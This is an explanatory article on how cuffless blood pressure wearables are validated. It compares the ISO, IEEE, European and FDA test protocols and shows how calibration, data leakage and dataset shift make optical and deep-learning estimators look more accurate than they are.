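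The tonometer did best, but its systolic errors in the laboratory were 0.3 ± 9.8 mmHg, with an SD above the cuff limit of 8. The SD fell to 8.1 in people with normal blood pressure and 7.8 in younger people, so a study that recruited only young people could have met criterion 1 with the same technology. Testing people only in the posture in which they had calibrated cut the SD by a further 15 to 20%. According to the website of the project, Microsoft's *Aurora*, earlier studies of cuffless devices had mostly tested small groups of young, healthy people.

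MDedge's *Cuffless blood pressure monitors* quotes a review of the project for clinicians by Mukkamala and several coauthors. They concluded that devices that analyse the pulse's shape, with or without its arrival time, were "of no additional value" compared with a model that predicted pressure without measuring anything. Mieloszyk and colleagues were less harsh, reporting that the tonometer beat the baselines. Even if it did, a tonometer works by pressing on an artery, so its result is little evidence that an optical watch would do the same.

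A newer analysis of the same data, *Context-Augmented, Session-Calibrated Blood Pressure Tracking from Photoplethysmography* (Adewumi and Oladunni, 2026), measured how much the optical signal improves blood pressure estimates. It used 7,879 readings from 653 participants, all taken after three initial cuff readings per participant for calibration. One model used the calibration readings, the time since calibration, and the posture and activity listed in the study protocol. A second model also used features from the PPG signal, which lowered the MAE by 0.21 mmHg for systolic pressure and 0.14 mmHg for diastolic.

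The typical systolic error of the models in this study was about 8 mmHg, so the PPG signal reduced it by less than 3%. Under the formula for *w*, the device would then track about a twentieth of any change not already predicted from time, posture and activity. When the researchers removed the timing information from both models, they could no longer be sure that PPG helped with diastolic pressure.

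Neither analysis rules out a useful optical sensor. Adewumi and Oladunni used hand-made features from ten-second recordings and had no pulse arrival times, so a network trained on the raw signal might extract more information. They also ran several experiments on the same participants, which makes small gains less trustworthy. But any developer can use Aurora's public data to test whether their sensor improves on the baseline, and because the gains so far are small, those who say their sensor tracks pressure have the burden of proof.

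The same data also test the assumption that the fake wristband's errors at rest would have an SD of only 6 mmHg. Adewumi and Oladunni call the wristband's rule "calibration retention". Later readings that the dataset labels as calibrations differed from the initial calibration by an average of 6.8 mmHg systolic, and other readings differed by 9.9. If the differences follow a bell curve, the SDs are about 8.5 and 12.4, so the wristband would narrowly fail criterion 1 on the first group and clearly fail it on the second.

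Aurora's return visits took place 21 to 33 hours after calibration, though, and a manufacturer that wanted to pass could test within minutes. The American Heart Association notes that most validation happens immediately after calibration, in static and controlled settings. The fake wristband's chance of passing therefore depends largely on how soon after calibration the investigators test it.

Frequent calibration can hide the same weakness in normal use. Mukkamala and colleagues describe a hospital system, ViSi Mobile, that recalibrates with its own automatic arm cuff whenever it detects a significant change in mean pressure. They found little published evidence on its accuracy between calibrations. In one of Adewumi and Oladunni's earlier analyses, the model started from the most recent cuff reading, sometimes only minutes old, instead of the initial ones. Using the most recent reading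 accounted for about 84% of the gain. A device that calibrates often enough will have small errors even if its sensor contributes nothing, because its accuracy then comes from the cuff.

### Does accuracy at rest still count?

Defenders of the cuff test make a good point that a device has to be accurate at rest before anything else about it matters. An international panel of researchers argued in *JAMA Cardiology* that cuffless devices must match the accuracy of cuff devices, according to UW Medicine's *Caution advised toward 'cuffless devices' BP readings*. Doctors diagnose hypertension by comparing resting readings with fixed thresholds, so a watch that reads 12 mmHg too high in a quiet room is unfit for diagnosis even if it tracks changes well.

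This makes resting accuracy necessary for diagnosis, so a failed resting test is informative. A pass is much less informative, because the fake wristband passes too. The test also can't show which of two passing devices is better, since the less responsive devices in the table of four have some of the best scores.

Investigators test cuffs only at rest too. Nobody gives participants a drug to check that a home monitor detects the resulting change in blood pressure, so it seems unfair to require a stricter test for a watch.

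Testing a cuff monitor on 85 people also tests its ability to follow one person's pressure over time, because it measures pressure from the cuff each time and carries nothing over from earlier readings that would help. If it is accurate on one person at 150 mmHg and another at 135, there is good reason to expect it to be accurate on a single person whose pressure falls from 150 to 135. The substitution is imperfect because an automatic cuff can be consistently off for one person, but such an error would mostly cancel out when the user compares two readings.

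Differences between people can't stand in for changes within one person when a wearable is calibrated. The device gets the difference between a person at 150 mmHg and one at 135 mmHg from their calibration readings, so its sensor only has to measure the small change since then. A study of 85 people at 85 different pressures therefore tests 85 times whether a resting person's pressure stays about the same, and adding more people would not help. The study is a better test of calibration-free devices, because their sensors have to detect the differences between people, but those differences may be lasting ones rather than changes over time.

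In response to criticism from the Aurora project, an FDA spokesman told MDedge that, under its requirements, the agency looks at whether a device uses the patient's current physiology or relies on values set by calibration or patient attributes. It checks this by having investigators deliberately change participants' blood pressure and by following natural changes over longer use. The scoping review *Wearable, cuffless, and portable devices for blood pressure monitoring (2015–2025)* lists similar tests of change, sleep and recalibration among those that standards bodies now recommend. Sceptics whom MDedge interviewed still doubted that a device's readings during such changes reflect the patient's real pressure.

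Tests of this kind would at least expose the fake wristband. Hove and colleagues had 38 volunteers squeeze a handgrip, do stressful mental arithmetic and put a hand in ice water. Each person's highest and lowest systolic pressures during the session differed by a median of 41 mmHg, and a device that repeated its calibration reading would have shown none of that change.

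## What tests have been written for cuffless devices?

Most protocols for cuffless devices now include a test that deliberately changes volunteers' blood pressure, as Hove and colleagues did. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) published the first such protocol, IEEE 1708, in 2014 and amended it in 2019. ISO published ISO 81060-3, for monitors that measure continuously, in 2022. The *European Society of Hypertension recommendations* (2023) cover devices that give separate readings, as most wearables do. The FDA issued its draft guidance in January 2026, and ISO is still writing ISO 81060-7, which will cover the same kind of device as the European recommendations.

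| Protocol | Devices covered | What the device has to do | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE 1708 | Wearable cuffless devices | Be accurate at rest, after a change in pressure, and some time after calibration | Published; the FDA accepts part of it |
| ISO 81060-3 | Continuous monitors | Agree with an arterial line | Published; under revision |
| European recommendations | Cuffless devices that give separate readings | Pass up to six tests, including sleep, exercise and drug treatment | Published |
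| FDA draft guidance | Cuffless devices for sale in the US | Be accurate at rest, until the next calibration is due, and after large rises and falls | Draft |
| ISO 81060-7 | Cuffless devices that give separate readings | Tests not yet public | Second committee draft |

### The two earlier standards

IEEE 1708 scores a device by its mean absolute difference from the reference (MAE). Under the 2014 edition, a device fails if its score is above 7 mmHg. If the errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, an MAE of 7 corresponds to an SD of about 8.8, so a device could pass IEEE 1708 and fail criterion 1 of ISO 81060-2. A device that always read 7 mmHg too high could also pass IEEE 1708 and fail criterion 1, because its mean error is over ISO's limit of 5.

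The FDA recognises IEEE 1708 only in part. It does not believe the standard's procedure for taking readings gives valid measurements, and it sees no statistical justification for the limits a device must meet to pass. It recommends the procedure and limits of ISO 81060-2 instead. Few developers have used the IEEE standard. In *Assessment of photoplethysmography-based blood pressure determinations*, van Vliet, Aalberts and colleagues (2025) attribute this to practical difficulties.

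ISO 81060-3 covers only continuous monitors. The FDA recommends it for these devices, except where it conflicts with ISO 81060-2. The European working group counts a device as intermittent if its readings are more than 30 seconds apart or if the user starts each one. A watch that gives a reading every half hour and a ring that measures on request therefore both fall outside ISO 81060-3.

### Six European tests

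The European working group sorted intermittent devices into nine types and gave each type its own selection from six tests. The selection depends on whether the device has to be set to its user, measures automatically, and takes readings in more than one position. The group counts entering age, height and weight as setting a device to its user, so Alysis-001, the Japanese wristband software that needs no cuff reading, still has to pass five tests.

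A wristband with cuff calibration has to pass all six tests. Van Vliet and colleagues tested one such wristband, the CardioWatch 287-2 from the Dutch company Corsano Health, in a study called RECAMO. The table shows how far each product had progressed through the tests in published studies.

| Test | What it checks | Alysis-001 | CardioWatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static | Accuracy at rest | Required | Required; covered by resting readings |
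| Device position | Accuracy after the sensor moves at least 20 cm up or down | Required | Tested |
| Treatment | Accuracy after a drug lowers the pressure | Required | Required, not yet done |
| Awake/asleep | Accuracy of the change between waking and sleep | Tested | Tested |
| Exercise | Accuracy when exercise raises the pressure | Required | Required, not yet done |
| Recalibration | Accuracy just before the next calibration is due | Not required | Tested |

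For automatic wearables, the awake/asleep test comes first, and the working group recommends the others only for devices that pass it. At least 35 people wear the device and an ambulatory cuff monitor together for 24 hours. By the cuff, at least 30% of them must have an average systolic pressure of 130 mmHg or more, and at least 30% must have an average below 120, with similar quotas for diastolic pressure. For each person, investigators subtract the average pressure during sleep from the average while awake, once for the device and once for the cuff. The difference between the two results is the error.

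These errors must have a mean within 5 mmHg of zero and an SD of no more than 8 mmHg, as in criterion 1. In the version of the test that Hongyo and colleagues applied to Alysis-001, the device's changes must also have a correlation of at least 0.70 with the cuff's. Van Vliet and colleagues used the limits of 5 and 8 mmHg in each of their tests.

A wristband that only repeats its calibration reading would fail the awake/asleep test badly. In the patients Hongyo and colleagues analysed, the cuff monitor recorded an average systolic fall of 16.8 mmHg during sleep, with an SD of 13.1 mmHg. The wristband would show no fall, so its error would have the same mean and SD.

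The maker of the fake could add a motion sensor and lower the displayed reading by 17 mmHg whenever the wearer seems to be asleep. This would remove the mean error, but the SD would still be 13.1 mmHg. In a group whose blood pressure falls by more similar amounts during sleep, the SD could drop below 8 mmHg, and the device would then fail only the correlation limit. It shows everyone the same fall, so its figures cannot correlate with the real ones.

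Correlation can also miss errors, because a device that showed exactly half of each person's fall would have a perfect correlation. The limit on mean error rules out such a device. With an average fall of 16.8 mmHg, a device has to show at least 70% of the fall on average to keep its mean error within 5 mmHg.

### How Alysis-001 did in the sleep test

Hongyo and colleagues enrolled 92 outpatients at a hospital in Osaka who were taking drugs for hypertension. They analysed 78, excluding eight who had too few valid readings during sleep, four who took the wristband off, and two with missing data. Arblet, the software's maker, computed the estimates without seeing the cuff readings, and a separate university department matched the two sets of data. Some of the study's authors work for Arblet.

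The software passed on all three limits. Its errors are for the readings taken while the arm was still:

| | Systolic | Diastolic | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average fall by the cuff (mmHg) | 16.8 | 11.6 | |
| Average fall by Alysis-001 (mmHg) | 12.6 | 8.5 | |
| Mean error, ignoring direction (mmHg) | 4.2 | 3.1 | 5 |
| SD of error (mmHg) | 5.3 | 3.6 | 8 |
| Correlation | 0.92 | 0.89 | at least 0.70 |

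Including readings taken during light activity made little difference. The systolic correlation is impressive for a device without cuff calibration. Alysis-001 did far better than assuming the same drop in blood pressure for every sleeper, which would have given errors with an SD of 13.1 mmHg in this group.

The mean error was much closer to its limit. Alysis-001 showed about three quarters of the average systolic fall, a shortfall of 4.2 mmHg. The 95% confidence interval for that shortfall runs from 3.0 to 5.4 mmHg, which includes values that would fail, so a different group of 78 patients could have given a different verdict.

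The missing quarter also affected how the software classified patients. In the cuff readings, 30 people had a blood pressure fall of less than 10% during sleep, a pattern linked to higher cardiovascular risk, and Alysis-001 identified 28 of them. It also put 12 of the other 48, whose falls were normal or large, in this group, so a quarter of them would have received a false warning. The test's limits allow this because they apply to the average error and its spread across all participants, and Hongyo and colleagues treat the classification as a separate result.

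### Are RECAMO's errors signed or absolute?

RECAMO is a larger study of the CardioWatch, a device calibrated with three cuff readings at the start. A machine-learned model combines those readings with personal details and features of the pulse. In the study, 150 patients from a hospital in Delft wore the device for 28 days and took three cuff readings a day at home, which gave about 4,000 comparisons. Another 40 patients wore it for 24 hours alongside an ambulatory cuff monitor. The investigators replaced 25 people who withdrew or whose data were missing or poor.

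In the abstract, van Vliet and colleagues report "mean errors" with SDs and compare them with the limits of 5 and 8 mmHg. Those limits apply to signed errors, where readings that are too high cancel readings that are too low. In the results section, however, they give the same awake/asleep figures as the "absolute difference" in the change, which ignores direction. The 24-hour results are also absolute.

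The 28-day figures are labelled "mean error" throughout, but they are probably absolute errors too. The systolic figure is between 3.8 and 4.3 mmHg in every band of blood pressure, from normal to severely raised. If these were signed errors, the wristband would have read about 4 mmHg too high at every level, which is harder to explain than absolute errors of that size. The 24-hour result, which is certainly absolute, is nearly the same at 3.65 mmHg.

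The distinction matters less for the pass than it might seem. Absolute and signed errors have the same squares, so if the absolute errors have a mean of *m* and an SD of *s*, the SD of the signed errors can be no larger than

$$\sqrt{m^2 + s^2}$$

and the signed mean must lie somewhere between −*m* and +*m*. The table applies this to the systolic results:

| Comparison | People | Published mean (SD), mmHg | Largest possible SD of signed errors, mmHg |
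|---|---|---|---|
| All 28 days | 150 | 3.84 (4.46) | 5.9 |
| Day 28, before recalibration | 85 | 2.49 (3.10) | 4.0 |
| Arm hanging down | 37 | 4.60 (4.23) | 6.2 |
| Change between waking and sleep | 37 | 2.36 (2.40) | 3.4 |

Every row meets criterion 1 whether the figures are signed or absolute. But if they are absolute, the published SDs understate the scatter, in one case by up to a third. Absolute figures also omit the direction of the errors, so the awake/asleep result wouldn't show whether the CardioWatch understates the fall in blood pressure during sleep, as Alysis-001 does.

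Another concern is that the SD of the absolute errors over the 28 days was larger than their mean, which suggests that most errors were small and some were much larger. If the errors followed a bell curve centred on zero, the SD would be about three quarters of the mean.

The average error was surprisingly lower on day 28 than over the whole month, though calibrations should become less accurate over time. However, two trained observers with a mercury gauge took the final reference readings, while patients took the daily ones at home, and only 85 of the 150 patients are in the final comparison. Van Vliet and colleagues give no score for a wristband that simply repeated its three starting readings, so it is hard to say how much of the accuracy came from the sensor. Their sample also had few extreme pressures, with only 45 of the roughly 4,000 comparisons in the highest range and too few low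 pressures to meet the quota.

Van Vliet and colleagues say their study covered four of the six European tests. It left out the exercise and treatment tests, which they plan to do. Those are the tests in which blood pressure moves furthest from the calibration reading, so a device that relies on that reading is most at risk of error.

Other devices have done worse against 24-hour monitoring. *Validation of a popular consumer-grade cuffless blood pressure device* found that about 95% of the device's systolic readings were within 30 mmHg of the cuff's, which implies that the differences had an SD of about 15 mmHg. The device also understated the fall in blood pressure during sleep and detected only about half of the people whose 24-hour average was high. Comparing only readings taken within ten minutes of each other, at similar heart rates, did not improve agreement.

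Aktiia's wristband shows how results can depend on the test. Van Vliet and colleagues cite a one-month study of 86 patients that found a systolic error of 0.46 ± 7.75 mmHg, which just meets criterion 1. *Wearable, cuffless, and portable devices for blood pressure monitoring (2015–2025)* summarises a later independent evaluation, which found that the wristband poorly tracked both the fall in blood pressure during sleep and the effect of medication.

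### The FDA's three tests

The FDA draft has fewer tests than the European recommendations but stricter scoring rules. It requires a static test for every cuffless device that reports an actual pressure. The manufacturer carries out this test shortly after calibration, with the participant seated and resting.

A stability test checks whether the device stays accurate until its next calibration is due. The FDA recommends that the label state a fixed period of accuracy. In its example, the manufacturer of a device with a 28-day label would test it on day 1, around day 14 and on day 28. The sessions should take place at different times of day so that the test captures the effect of the body's daily rhythm. Devices need this test if they rely on a calibration reading or any other stored state.

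The change test is for those devices too, and also for devices that rely on personal details such as age. At least 30% of the systolic readings must be 15 mmHg or more above the calibration reading, and at least 30% must be 15 mmHg or more below it. For diastolic pressure the threshold is 10 mmHg. (The draft defines these changes from the point of calibration, which a device like Alysis-001 doesn't have, so its maker would have to agree another starting point with the agency.)

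The quotas are enough to catch a wristband that repeats its calibration reading. Its error equals the change in pressure with the sign reversed. The smallest spread that the systolic quotas allow has 30% of readings exactly 15 mmHg up, 30% exactly 15 mmHg down, and 40% unchanged:

$$\text{SD} = \sqrt{0.3 \times 15^2 + 0.3 \times 15^2 + 0.4 \times 0^2} = \sqrt{135} \approx 11.6$$

The SD limit is 8 mmHg, so the fake wristband fails however the manufacturer arranges the study. The FDA also recommends scoring only the people whose pressure changed enough. If that excludes the 40% whose pressure didn't change, and rises and falls are equally common, the SD is at least 15 mmHg.

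The test also reverses the four devices' ranking from the earlier resting test. The devices are the fake and three versions of a real sensor with random errors of 9 mmHg. As before, *w* is the share of the sensor's signal that the device adds to its calibration reading.

| Device | *w* | SD of error at rest (mmHg) | SD of error in the change test (mmHg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake wristband | 0 | 6.0 | 11.6 |
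| Trained on small changes | 0.31 | 5.0 | 8.5 |
| Trained on medium changes | 0.64 | 6.2 | 7.1 |
| Trained on large changes | 0.83 | 7.6 | 7.7 |

The version with the best resting score now fails, and the two that respond most to the sensor both pass. A developer who trains a model only on resting data would have to start again.

However, a device that understates every change can pass this test. A device with no random error that displays only a third of each change would read 10 mmHg too low after a rise of 15 mmHg and 10 too high after a fall of 15. These errors would cancel in the mean, and their SD would be 7.7 mmHg with the smallest spread that the quotas allow, so the device would meet criterion 1. It would fail criterion 2 if each person supplied changes in one direction only, but if each person supplied both, the errors would cancel in the personal averages too. Scoring rises and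 falls separately would close this gap, because the mean error after each large rise would be −10 mmHg, twice the limit.

The diastolic quotas are weaker. If every change were exactly 10 mmHg, the same calculation would give the fake wristband an SD of 7.7 mmHg, just under the limit of 8. Real changes would usually exceed the 10 mmHg threshold, and an average size of 11 mmHg would raise the SD above the limit. The wristband would fail on systolic pressure in either case.

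The FDA applies both of ISO's criteria to each test and recommends that manufacturers do not pool the results. Pooling would be a simple way to rescue a bad device. Take the fake wristband on the 28-day schedule, with the same number of readings on day 1, on day 14, on day 28 and in the change test. If its errors at rest had an SD of 6 on all three days, the pooled SD would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{6^2 + 6^2 + 6^2 + 11.6^2}{4}} \approx 7.8$$

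and it would meet criterion 1 overall while missing every large change.

The FDA's draft is not binding. The agency invited comments for 60 days after announcing it, and in late August 2026 still labeled it on its website as a draft and "not for implementation". Even a final version would only contain recommendations, and manufacturers could use another approach that satisfies the law. However, the agency says the draft reflects its current review practice, so it probably already affects how reviewers judge applications.

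### The dispute over ISO 81060-7

ISO's standard for these devices is further from completion. A ballot on its second committee draft opened on 19 August 2026, according to the entry for ISO's *Non-invasive sphygmomanometers* (2026). National standards bodies comment and vote at this stage, and further drafts and votes normally follow before publication.

The standard will cover devices with and without calibration, for patients of all ages and for uses that include 24-hour monitoring and exercise stress tests. It will also require manufacturers to disclose additional information in the documents supplied with devices that pass. This broad scope does not guarantee demanding tests. ISO 81060-2 also covers 24-hour monitors, but its main test is done on people who are seated.

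The American Heart Association statement of December 2025 predicted that ISO 81060-7 would also test devices "in a controlled laboratory environment", on awake people, with auscultation as the reference. Its writing group did not expect the standard to cover sleep or the response to drugs, which are two of the main reasons for wanting a wearable.

Alpert and two colleagues involved in the ISO work replied in February 2026 and did not deny the prediction. They wrote that ISO's confidentiality rules kept them from disclosing details, but confirmed that the new standard would follow the same scope, structure and methods as the rest of the series, "adapted and reinforced" for cuffless devices. They defended those methods by pointing out that laboratory protocols of this kind have supported automatic monitors for almost 40 years and have brought tens of millions of devices to market, with benefits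 they called unquestionably greater than the risks. They also invited the people who wrote the statement to join the work.

Validation standards have a track record, but with devices that squeeze the artery at every reading. The new standard's value for calibrated wearables depends on what "reinforced" turns out to mean. If the standard includes a test of blood pressure changes with quotas like the FDA's, laboratory testing would be much less of a problem, because investigators can raise a person's pressure there too.

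Sola works for Aktiia, Friedman consults for Aktiia and four other companies, and Alpert consults for Midmark. Standards groups have always included company engineers, who know a great deal about these devices. But Aktiia's wristband would more easily pass a protocol without tests of sleep or treatment, since an independent evaluation found it weak on both.

### Are the tests practical?

The British and Irish Hypertension Society's briefing *Validation of Cuffless Blood Pressure (BP) Devices* (2025) reports manufacturers' objections that the European tests are impractical and stricter than those for cuffs. It also describes the tests as complex and notes that nobody had yet carried them out in full for any cuffless device. RECAMO left two of six tests undone, and the Alysis-001 study left four of five.

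The complaint that these tests are too strict is partly right. A cuff maker needs one session with each of 85 people. The FDA draft starts with 85 people aged 21 to 50 and adds at least 85 for each special group the device is meant for, such as people over 50, people with irregular heart rhythms, people on drugs that act on the blood vessels, and pregnant women. A watch for adults of all ages, including those with irregular rhythms or on such drugs, would need 340 people. With a 28-day label, each person would go through four rounds of measurement, for a total of 1,360 rounds.

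The large number is due to the sensor, though, because age, drugs and pregnancy all change the arteries that an optical estimate depends on. Stability testing exists only because the device needs calibration. A manufacturer that found this testing too expensive could shorten the calibration period on the label, but users would then have to recalibrate with a cuff more often.

The European tests are less demanding in one respect, because they can use as few as 35 people. By AAMI's formula, a sample of 35 estimates the share of tolerable errors only to within about 11 percentage points, compared with 7 for a sample of 85. That is weak evidence for approving a device that millions might wear, and it makes narrow passes like Alysis-001's hard to interpret.

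BIHS proposes a different compromise for devices that take occasional readings. A first study of about 40 people would check whether the device agrees with a reference well enough to continue. Clinics would then use it alongside standard care in about 400 people. This second stage would bring AAMI's margin down to about 3 points and include a wider range of ages, skin tones, drugs and room temperatures. To test tracking over weeks, the society suggests comparing the device's estimates before and after patients start treatment. But routine care does not guarantee large changes in pressure. Without quotas like the FDA's, most of the 400 might have steady readings, and a device that repeats its calibration could still pass.

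The committees have not agreed, but doctors already have advice in a European Society of Cardiology statement by Ochoa, Abreu and colleagues, published in May 2026. *Cuffless Blood Pressure Monitoring Devices* advises against using the devices for clinical decisions because their accuracy has not been sufficiently validated. It also calls for separate requirements for each category of device, which is closer to the European approach than to a single test for all devices.

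The protocols are least specific about machine learning. The FDA recommends that manufacturers describe the data and methods they used to train a model, and it warns that studies of devices with machine-learned parts may need more participants or further tests. It doesn't specify how many of either, and it advises manufacturers to consult the agency before starting a study.

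## Do deep-learning estimators stay accurate on people they were not trained on?

Mostly they do not. When researchers keep the test people out of the training data, the systolic mean absolute error is usually between 10 and 20 mmHg, not much better than always guessing the average pressure. Many papers still report errors of 2 to 5 mmHg, and a large part of the gap comes from how researchers split the data.

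### One patient on both sides of the test

Suppose a hospital has an hour of finger PPG and arterial-line pressure from one patient. A developer cuts the hour into 360 windows of 10 seconds and labels each with its systolic pressure. The developer mixes these with other patients' windows, then randomly assigns 80% to training and 20% to testing. About 288 of this patient's windows train the network and about 72 test it.

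Pressure usually changes little in 10 seconds, and 96% of the test windows have at least one immediate neighbour in the training set. The network can therefore score well by recognising a patient's pulse and repeating the pressure it learned for that patient, which doesn't work for people it was not trained on. This is leakage, meaning that information about the test data has reached the model during training. The basic remedy is a subject-wise split, which puts all of a person's windows in either the training set or the test set.

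Information about the test subjects can leak into a model even when none of them are in the training set. Potail and colleagues point out that developers often normalise the signal, choose features or set quality thresholds on the whole dataset before splitting it by subject.

The best-documented case is PPG2ABP, a network that reconstructs the arterial pressure wave from PPG. Mehta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the challenges of blood pressure estimation via photoplethysmogram*, read its published code and found that its windows overlapped by five seconds before the random split. With an 80/20 split, about 64% of test windows then consist entirely of signal that the network has already trained on. Mehta and colleagues retrained the same network with three ways of dividing the data:

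| How the data were divided | Mean systolic error (mmHg) | SD of error (mmHg) |
|---|---|---|
| Overlapping windows at random, as published | −1.2 | 8.0 |
| Whole recordings at random, so patients appear on both sides | 5.1 | 16.2 |
| Patients kept apart | 1.1 | 23.1 |

The SD in the first row is right at the 8 mmHg limit of ISO 81060-2, and the SD in the last row is nearly three times that limit. The last row is also no better than always guessing the average, which gives an SD of about 22 mmHg on a dataset from the same hospital records.

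Some published errors are too low to be credible. Potail and colleagues list a 2025 network with a systolic MAE of 1.88 mmHg and a 2024 one with 2.16 mmHg, neither with a reported subject-wise split. In the Withings study, two trained observers listening to the same cuff deflation differed with an SD of 2.1 mmHg, which corresponds to an MAE of about 1.7 mmHg. To achieve the errors in Potail's list, an optical sensor would have to match the reference almost as closely as two trained observers match each other.

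Developers can also make the task easier by dropping difficult data. Mehta and colleagues trained their own network on systolic pressures from 65 to 200 mmHg and got an SD of 15.8. When they kept only readings from 75 to 150, as some published studies do, the SD fell to 12.4. That range excludes everyone with moderate or severe hypertension. Strict filtering for clean signals cut their network's error by about 30% but removed 63% of the data. Some well-known studies used less than a tenth of the recordings available to them.

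Short recordings also make calibrated models look more accurate than they are. The recordings in this hospital data last about six minutes on average. Mehta and colleagues averaged the true pressure over the first three windows of each recording and used that average as the prediction for the rest. This gave an error SD of 8.6 mmHg, lower than the 9.8 mmHg from their network, which was calibrated on the first window.

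### Many models barely beat the average

*A benchmark for machine-learning based non-invasive blood pressure estimation using photoplethysmogram* (González, Hsieh and Chen, 2023) compared 11 models on four public datasets, preparing the signal the same way each time to keep the comparison fair. Where the data identified people, nobody was in both the training and test sets. The baseline always predicted the average blood pressure of the training set.

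The Sensors dataset has 1,195 intensive-care patients. The UCI dataset has 10,793 recordings from intensive care, without patient identities. BCG has 40 mostly healthy volunteers, and PPG-BP has 218 people with cardiovascular disease, each with a single cuff reading. The systolic results in mmHg were:

| Dataset | MAE of average guess | MAE of best model | Improvement | SD of best model's error |
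|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors | 17.6 | 15.6 | 11% | 19.7 |
| UCI | 17.6 | 16.6 | 6% | 20.7 |
| BCG | 12.3 | 11.4 | 7% | 16.4 |
| PPG-BP | 16.4 | 13.1 | 20% | 16.7 |

Every SD is at least twice the limit of 8 mmHg, even though these are the best models for each dataset, chosen after the results were known. One deep network, SpectroResNet, did worse on all four datasets than always guessing the average blood pressure.

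Deep learning didn't clearly help, either. Older methods that use hand-designed pulse features performed best on three datasets, though only narrowly on Sensors. A deep network performed best only on UCI, the largest dataset, where nobody can rule out leakage because the same patient may have several recordings under different numbers.

### Hospital patients as stand-ins for wearers

Researchers use hospital data because it includes readings from an arterial line, which measures pressure at every heartbeat. MIMIC-III holds recordings from about 30,000 intensive-care patients, and VitalDB holds recordings from 6,388 people during surgery. PulseDB combines cleaned segments from both. Unlike a typical watch wearer, these patients lie still, many are sedated or anaesthetised, and their circulation may be unstable. A clinical clip also reads the fingertip, whereas a watch reads the back of the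 wrist. According to *The 2023 wearable photoplethysmography roadmap*, the signal at the wrist is small and may come from low-pressure vessels in the skin rather than arteries.

In PulseDB, the people with long recordings come mainly from intensive care, so they dominate a training set built from windows.

The Aurora data are closer to real use, but their reference values come from intermittent cuff readings, so they have far fewer labels. Potail and colleagues cite an analysis by Shen and colleagues that found average errors of about 14 mmHg systolic and 10 mmHg diastolic on the daily-life recordings.

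A model trained on one kind of patient may not work on another. Weber-Boisvert and colleagues (whose study Potail and colleagues also describe) trained models on MIMIC and tested them on PPG-BP, then did the reverse. The models lost nearly all their predictive power in both directions. Even after adjustment for heart rate, 20 of 31 pulse features differed significantly between the two datasets.

### Accuracy on outside datasets

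Moulaeifard, Charlton and Strodthoff (2025) ran the largest test of this kind for deep networks in *Generalizable deep learning for photoplethysmography-based blood pressure estimation*. They trained five networks on PulseDB, then tested one of the best on González and colleagues' four datasets. They report MAE, so the SD limit of 8 has to be converted. For normally distributed errors centred on zero, the SD is about 1.25 times the MAE, so the limit corresponds to an MAE of about 6.4. This relation holds well on the Sensors dataset, where the average guess has an MAE of 17.6 and an SD of 21.8, a ratio of 1.24.

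| Test (systolic / diastolic, mmHg) | MAE | Approximate SD |
|---|---|---|
| People whose data were also in training | 9.0 / 5.8 | 11.3 / 7.3 |
| New people from the same databases | 13.9 / 8.5 | 17.4 / 10.7 |
| Always guessing the median for those new people | 16.5 / 9.8 | 20.7 / 12.2 |
| Outside datasets, lowest error | 10.0 / 5.9 | 12.5 / 7.4 |
| Outside datasets, highest error | 18.6 / 10.3 | 23.3 / 12.9 |

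Moulaeifard and colleagues describe the first row as results with "subject-specific calibration", but the calibration used no cuff reading. Each test patient supplied an average of 326 training windows, or 54 minutes of signal recorded with an arterial line in place, which no wearer could provide. The row shows the benefit of having the same person in both the training and test sets, but the systolic SD is still above 8 mmHg.

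On people it was not trained on, the network's systolic error was 15% lower than that from always guessing the median. Its mean absolute error rose to 19.4 mmHg on another test set with more extreme pressures, loosely following the AAMI rules. On such sets, the networks' readings were typically more than 10 mmHg too low on average, over twice the 5 mmHg limit for mean error. Testing that meets the ISO 81060-2 quotas for high pressure would therefore reveal this weakness, which testing on a random sample of patients mostly misses.

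The outside results in the table are more favourable than they look. Moulaeifard and colleagues trained the network on nine different selections of PulseDB, and the range of 10.0 to 18.6 reflects the best selection for each outside dataset. Their full systolic results, with González and colleagues' average guess for comparison, are:

| Outside dataset | Best of nine (MAE, mmHg) | Worst of nine | Average guess |
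|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors | 16.3 | 40.9 | 17.6 |
| UCI | 19.7 | 44.9 | 17.6 |
| PPG-BP | 18.7 | 35.7 | 16.4 |
| BCG | 10.1 | 27.0 | 12.3 |

(The UCI result is slightly above the 18.6 in the paper's abstract.) Of the 36 combinations of training and test data, two beat the average guess, and they used different training selections. The comparison slightly favors the average guess, which comes from people in the test dataset, while the networks were not trained on that dataset. A manufacturer selling to the public also has to estimate blood pressure for people outside its training data.

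Moulaeifard and colleagues trace much of the loss of accuracy to differences in blood pressure between datasets. Surgical patients in VitalDB average 116 mmHg systolic, and the Sensors patients average 134. A network trained on VitalDB gives estimates skewed towards 116. When they gave more weight in training to pressures common in the target dataset, the average systolic error on outside datasets fell by 2.7 mmHg, but 45% of the outside results got worse. This method also requires knowing the target group's distribution of pressures in advance.

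Differences in blood pressure between the datasets cannot explain the worst failures. MIMIC patients average 123 mmHg, so a device that always showed 123 would have an MAE of about 20 mmHg on the Sensors patients. The networks trained on MIMIC had errors of 33 to 41 mmHg, although the Sensors dataset also comes from MIMIC-III. A likely cause is how the signals were prepared, since the outside datasets use shorter windows and their own cleaning steps. If so, a change that most people would consider routine can make the same network useless, and an audit has to cover the filters and window length as well as the network.

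### Does a network's stated uncertainty warn the user?

An unreliable estimate would do less harm if it came with a range that accurately reflected its uncertainty, such as "130, probably between 105 and 155". Moulaeifard, Bench and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Reliability Under Domain Shift*, tested whether such ranges stay accurate for people the model was not trained on. They trained a network on 1,158 surgical patients from VitalDB and tested it on 144 others and on the same four outside datasets.

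A network can produce a range by outputting two numbers, a pressure *μ* and a variance *σ²*. Training then minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\sigma^2 + \frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

where *y* is the reference reading. A small *σ* makes a wrong estimate costly through the second term, and a large *σ* is costly through the first, so the best strategy is to state the error's true size. This captures scatter in the data, but not doubt about the network itself. To estimate that doubt, the team used two methods. In an ensemble, they trained five copies of the network from different random starting points and measured how far their answers spread. In dropout, they ran a single network repeatedly with a random part of it switched off each time.

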